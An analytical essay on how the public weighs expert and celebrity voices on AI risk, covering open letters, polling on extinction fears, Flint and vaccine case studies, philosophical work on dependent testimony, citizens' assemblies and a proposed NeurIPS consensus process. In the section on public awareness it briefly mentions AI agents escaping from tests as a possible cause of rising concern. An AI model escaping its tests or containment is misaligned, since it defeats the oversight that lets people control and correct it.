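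For now, AI is less politically divisive than many scientific subjects. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale, while the difference for AI scientists was 0.28 points in 2025. A celebrity with strong political associations could win over one side and put off the other, which may be a good reason to recruit Bannon and Prince Harry together. Nobody has tested whether a politically mixed list avoids this problem or puts off people on both sides.

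### Attention, belief and support for regulation

Fame attracts attention, and campaigners can buy some of that attention. ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction from AI, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures don't measure how many viewers changed their minds or remembered the subject later.

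Attention to a warning can fade before people act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined online searches after the 2023 pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on Adam Raine's death and similar cases. Searches are a crude measure of interest, but hundreds of eminent signatories seem to have prompted fewer people to look for information than one family's story did.

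More Americans now associate AI with human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many people named AI, without prompting, among the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. It rose by only three points in the year when the statement on extinction came out with its famous signatories, and that rise is within the margin of error for surveys of about 300 people. The latest rise followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests, and the Observatory's author thinks those incidents and AI's rapid progress may have caused it. That fits what Engagious saw in its focus groups, though nobody can separate the effect of the incidents from that of the experts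 who commented on them.

Believing in a danger doesn't necessarily make people act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. On jobs and children, a plain description of the risk worked better than an appeal to consensus, the kind of appeal people make with a list of signatories. But respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

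A British trial had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. However, Neuroscience News reports that University of Zurich researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people and found that stories of future catastrophe raised concern about such a catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

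People can also support regulation without believing in catastrophe. Participants in the first Engagious round backed all six policies they were asked about, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a disaster. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that voters preferred required safeguards both to a ban and to no regulation. The institute favours regulation, but it paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, and support for oversight held up when it reworded the questions. Support is already so broad that a famous advocate has little room to raise it, but could still make voters care more about regulation.

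People's confidence in the regulator may matter more to their support for regulation than their fear of AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message did most to raise people's sense of the risk, but explaining that the rules would work seemed to do even more than fear to raise support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a related pattern in survey answers, where people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, and people who trusted AI companies to develop it safely were less likely to.

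Some of the liberals in the second Engagious round believed the warning but doubted that regulation would work, because they expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. An actor or a Nobel laureate in physics can't do much to reassure her. A retired aviation inspector who could explain how safety rules get enforced might do better, but nobody has tested that either.

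## The risks of admitting too few and too many

Anyone who decides whom to hear can turn away somebody who is right, or give a platform to somebody who is persuasive but wrong. A stricter rule makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer. The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as does the best threshold for releasing a model.

If too few people get a hearing, they may all overlook the same thing. Goldman notes that a research community that leaves out some viewpoints can fail to gather certain evidence or to see why it matters. A small circle of technical experts on the most capable AI models would include many employees of the companies that build them, so those companies' interests could shape the advice even if nobody lied. The public might then reject the advice even if it was right. In a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, 57 per cent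 had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, but only 10 per cent had high trust in technology companies, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

If too many people are heard, some will be confidently wrong, and a novice will struggle to tell which. Listeners also tend to remember the most vivid story, so a rare and horrifying harm can draw attention away from a common, dull one. An open debate favours campaigns that can recruit celebrities or pay influencers, whether or not their cause is good.

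### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, stopped buying its water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. A state-appointed emergency manager was running the city in place of its elected officials. The river water was highly corrosive and the city's treatment plant did nothing to control the corrosion, so lead from old pipes got into the drinking water.

Flint residents complained about their water, but the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality kept insisting that it was safe. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) concluded that the department and the state health department "stubbornly worked to discredit and dismiss" people who tried to raise the alarm. Some of the governor's senior staff suggested changing course, but he did not do so until October 2015, partly because the environmental department continued to reassure him.

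In an earlier letter, the task force said the department often responded to warnings with "aggressive dismissal, belittlement", and attempts to discredit the people involved, as Connecticut Public (2016) reported. The department's director and spokesman both resigned the day the letter became public, according to Michigan Public's *Task force lays most blame for Flint water crisis on MDEQ* (2015).

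Flint's residents could describe what came out of their taps, but scientists had to establish how much lead was in it. Officials dismissed some of those scientists too. When the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed in September 2015 that more of the city's children had high levels of lead in their blood, the state disputed her figures, then confirmed them about a week later. Besides snobbery, officials had another motive for dismissing the warnings, because accepting them meant admitting their own mistake. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force credited the exposure of the problem to residents, journalists, and people inside and outside government with the expertise and willingness to challenge officials.

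### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the Lancet, a leading medical journal, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Vaccines and autism*, a study of Italian mothers' beliefs, recounts that the journal retracted the paper in 2010, pointing out that parts of it were false, and that Wakefield lost the right to practise medicine. Many later studies have found no link.

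The American actress Jenny McCarthy told television audiences that her son became autistic after a vaccination. Years later, researchers in northern California asked people why they distrusted vaccines. One interviewee, quoted in *You Don’t Know If It’s the Truth or a Lie*, could not remember which vaccine McCarthy had blamed, but said the story had made them think that "maybe vaccines are actually not really good for you".

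One interview can't show how many people McCarthy influenced, but doubt about vaccines outlasted the paper. *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* cites a 2015 Gallup survey in which 6 per cent of American adults believed that vaccines were linked to autism and 52 per cent were unsure. In 2019 the figures were 10 and 46 per cent. In a 2025 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, 23 per cent said a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was definitely or probably true. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so part of the rise in belief may not be real.

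McCarthy spoke as a parent as well as a celebrity. Like the parents who testified to the Senate about chatbots, she was well placed to describe what happened to her son but not to establish what caused it.

Listening only to people with credentials would have failed in both cases. It would have favoured the Michigan regulators, who were wrong, and Wakefield, whose paper passed a leading journal's checks before any celebrity repeated it. The truth came out in both cases because somebody tested the claim. It is much less risky to give people a hearing so that others can test what they say than so that the public will believe them. When a test is as easy as sampling tap water, officials have little excuse for turning anyone away. A warning about superintelligence has no comparable test, so people fall back on asking who believes it and how many do.

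### Why counting heads misleads

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI model can help an amateur break into a bank's network. A researcher then reports that it can. The listener knows that such researchers make this kind of report in 80 per cent of cases where the claim is true and 20 per cent of cases where it is false, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true.

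The listener updates the belief by multiplying the odds by four. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If a second researcher runs a separate test and reports the same result, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64 per cent.

A second speaker who only repeats the first adds nothing. The table shows why. It lists how many of 1,000 hypothetical claims of this sort (100 true and 900 false) would get the reports described.

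| Who reports the claim | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two researchers with separate tests | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| One researcher and a follower who repeats everything | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| One researcher and a follower who repeats 40 per cent of reports, true or false | 32 | 72 | 31% |
| One researcher and a colleague who checks the work, accepting 80 per cent of true reports and 40 per cent of false ones | 64 | 72 | 47% |

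Goldman's example of a follower who repeats everything is a guru's disciple. A thousand disciples would leave the listener at 31 per cent, because they would all have agreed with the guru even if the guru had been wrong. A follower who repeats only some of what the guru says is no more useful if the choice of what to repeat is unrelated to whether it is true. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A second believer counts as extra evidence only if, given what the first believes, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

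Like the colleague in the table's last row, the second believer can do some independent work without starting from scratch, by listening to the first speaker's reasons, looking for objections and finding that those objections fail. Goldman also concludes that a small group of reliable people who reached their views separately can outweigh a much larger group who followed a leader.

Coady (2007) replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the reply in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of a weather forecaster. If several sensible people believe a forecast only because they trust the forecaster, their agreement can still be informative, because they may know a lot about which forecasters have been right before even if they know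 nothing about the weather. In the bank example, learning that careful people trust the researcher might lead the listener to treat the report as six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, rather than four times. The chance that the claim is true would then rise from 31 to 40 per cent.

A defender of Goldman could answer that people who choose carefully whom to follow aren't blind followers. They are more likely to follow a competent speaker, and a competent speaker is more likely to be right, so their agreement depends partly on the truth. Barnett is sympathetic to a similar answer in *Belief Dependence*. On either account, followers' agreement is useful to a listener only if they know something about the speaker that the listener doesn't.

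Barnett's own proposal is to ask how far the listener could have predicted the agreement. If hearing one person's opinion lets the listener predict the next person's with certainty, the two opinions count as one. People can be dependent in this sense without copying anybody. In Barnett's example, millions of people tell male chickens from female by how they strut, while one person, Dawn, goes by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When Dawn calls a chicken female and everybody else calls it male, a bystander should think either sex equally likely, because the millions have all applied the same test.

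If a hundred AI researchers expect a catastrophe because they accept the same argument about how intelligent machines will behave, their agreement shows that the argument convinces people like them, but it doesn't amount to a hundred separate findings. The same is true if a hundred researchers dismiss the danger because they share an assumption about the limits of language models.

### Reading an open letter

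Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and will.i.am. A reader who wants to know whether superintelligence is dangerous should start with the researchers' opinions. These opinions are partly dependent on one another, because the researchers have read one another's work and some have been colleagues for decades. But the opinion of a researcher who has looked hard for flaws in a colleague's reasoning still adds some evidence, as in the last row of the table.

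The musicians and broadcasters add very little to this. They might help if, as in Coady's example, they were good judges of which AI researchers to trust, but nothing about their work suggests that they are. Their signatures add even less because campaigners naturally approach famous people they expect to agree, and on Barnett's account predictable agreement adds nothing.

An open letter also hides disagreement, because it shows who signed but not how many people the organisers asked. Twenty researchers' signatures are stronger evidence of agreement if the organisers asked 21 researchers than if they asked 2,000. The AI Impacts survey has its faults, but it did count the researchers who thought the risk was negligible.

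Counting signatures is the right way to learn what people want, but it is a mistake to treat the total as a measure of the danger from AI. Many of the statement's signatories were ordinary members of the public, and as expressions of a political wish, their signatures count as much as Hinton's.

### Labels, disclosure and track records

Organisers can list signatories by role, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. This takes almost no work and stops readers from mistaking an actor's signature for a research finding. But somebody has to decide who counts as a scientist, which revives the disputes over where to draw the line. Labels also don't show whether two scientists reached their views independently. Asking each signatory which part of the statement they can vouch for, and why, would help more. Bruce Schneier might then have noticed that the 2023 statement was about extinction before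 he signed it. Organisers would get fewer signatures this way, because busy and famous people are more likely to sign a statement than to write a paragraph.

Disclosing money and employment helps guard against industry capture and hired fame. A reader who knows that a company pays a witness, or that a campaign pays an influencer, can look for confirmation elsewhere. Navaie's proposed research code would require safety papers to make the same disclosures. Disclosure also takes little effort, but it doesn't tell the reader how much to discount a person's claims. Readers can also use a long list of interests as an excuse to ignore everyone on it. The EU avoids that problem by barring people with company ties from its scientific panel, but the panel loses their inside knowledge.

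Published track records are the best protection against people who are confident and wrong. A newspaper could print a pundit's past forecasts and their outcomes beside the latest one. That would have exposed the weakness of some famous predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists. But someone would have to choose which forecasts to score and keep scoring them for years. Scoring also favours people who make short-term predictions that others can check, and a careful researcher who declines to guess would have no record. The Forecasting Research Institute found that track records are so far of little help with the gravest risks.

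### Asking people about what they know

Committees can hear a wide range of people without treating them as experts on everything. Kahn and Kohli, in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, compare evaluating an AI system to designing an airliner. The designers need structural engineers to make sure the plane can bear its loads and passengers to judge whether it is comfortable, but neither group should decide the other's question.

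Kahn and Kohli had difficulty finding out what villagers in rural Togo thought about the privacy of their mobile phone records. During the Covid pandemic, the country's government gave cash to poor people and used machine learning on such records to decide who was eligible. The researchers began by asking which uses of phone data the villagers would support or forbid, and often got blank stares. Many villagers said they knew little about phone data, let alone how anyone could misuse it.

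Kahn and Kohli decided that they had asked the villagers the wrong question, where a committee might have concluded that the villagers had nothing to contribute. They used pictures and stories to explain what the records contained and what someone could infer from them, then asked people how they would feel if a spouse, the rest of the household, the village, the government or researchers saw their records. This time the villagers had plenty to say. They worried about what would happen if people close to them found things out, while privacy specialists had written about surveillance, consent and the risk that someone could identify people in anonymous data. Both groups had valid concerns, and a review by either one alone would have missed those of the other.

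Matching people to questions protects against blind spots and against confident error, since it limits each witness to what they know. It costs time and skill, because somebody has to travel, explain the technology and rewrite the questions when they fail. It also moves the gatekeeping to an earlier stage. Kahn and Kohli end with five open questions:

- Are there other kinds of expert besides trained specialists and people with direct experience?
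- How can an evaluator identify which experts a question needs, and how many?
- How can people without technical training give useful advice on a technical system?
- What counts as a harm, and which harms come first?
- What should happen when experts disagree?

They add "Who decides?" to the second and fourth questions but don't answer it. A company that evaluates its own model would decide both, and could leave out an inconvenient group by never asking a question the group could answer.

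### A citizens' assembly in Lausanne

Citizens' assemblies take some of that power from the usual gatekeepers by choosing members partly by lot. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. It had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to take part. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to balance the group by age, sex, education and politics.

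The lottery could only partly correct for who had volunteered. In the questionnaire, 11.2 per cent of respondents placed themselves well to the right politically, but only 6.8 per cent of the volunteers and 8.1 per cent of the final group did. The organisers did better on education, choosing a group in which 37.5 per cent had been to university, compared with about 49 per cent of the volunteers.

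The members heard from specialists and two members of parliament, then wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI's ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents had been very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. No proposal deals directly with that danger, though the members asked in their opening statement for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

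By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average. The EPFL AI Center reports no comparison group, so news coverage or the members' wish to please their hosts could explain some of the change. But Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a similar result from an experiment that had a comparison group. People who learned how governments could use AI in parole decisions, refugee placement and a welfare-to-work scheme became more supportive of it.

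Whoever briefs an assembly therefore has a great deal of influence. The main speaker in Lausanne was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that had organised and partly funded the event. One of the proposals asks for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. This could happen without anyone behaving badly, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But when 40 people have listened to the same expert, their agreement does not independently confirm what the expert told them. It is much better evidence of what ordinary people would want if they accepted the briefing.

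Organisers elsewhere have found ways to reduce this problem. According to Stanford FSI, academics and non-profit groups from outside the project checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy for a forum on AI agents in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares 202 Americans who discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in a second Stanford project in October 2025 with 273 who did not take part.

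Assemblies help most with public distrust and questions of value, such as whether patients should always be able to see a human doctor. An Irish jury of 24 people spent the autumn of 2024 on AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee has since asked for a full citizens' assembly on AI, RTÉ reported. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and governments can ignore them. They also can't estimate how likely a disaster is, because members don't become experts in four days.

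### A scientific consensus from NeurIPS

Scientific bodies could state what researchers agree on, so that novices don't have to count how many experts hold each view. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS take on this role. It is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that many researchers produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that no established process helps researchers reach agreement.

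The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of experts selects them for their knowledge and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. They express uncertainty in terms with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

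This process addresses part of Goldman's worry. Authors who spend months challenging one another's reasons before they agree are more like the colleague who checks the work than the guru's disciples, whereas an open letter involves no such process.

Bommasani suggests starting with small trials: a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after it. The first topics would be technical. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good enough sign of danger to trigger legal duties, as it did under President Biden's executive order on AI. How much testing the law should make companies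 pay for would remain a political question.

Some researchers will say that policy is outside the conference's scope, or that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, that climate scientists were once divided too, and that people who expect different results can often agree on how to measure them. These are good answers for questions about testing, but they work less well for broader questions. The IPCC has separate groups of specialists for the effects of climate change and for ways to limit it, while a machine learning conference has far fewer people who study hospitals, labour markets or crime. A NeurIPS consensus on those subjects would therefore repeat the mistake of admitting too few experts.

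The conference also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. Bommasani thinks it could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. But the conference can replace a reviewer who has a conflict more easily than it can do without its main funders. A consensus that suited those companies would look suspicious even if it was correct.

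Seeking agreement also has a drawback, which Bommasani acknowledges. Critics of the IPCC say that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and so plays down extreme ones. AI researchers disagree most about extreme risks, so a statement limited to what they all accept would include the least about the dangers that frighten people most. The IPCC can describe rival interpretations and attach its authors' dissenting comments. NeurIPS could do the same, though officials who want a single clear answer might find the result harder to use.
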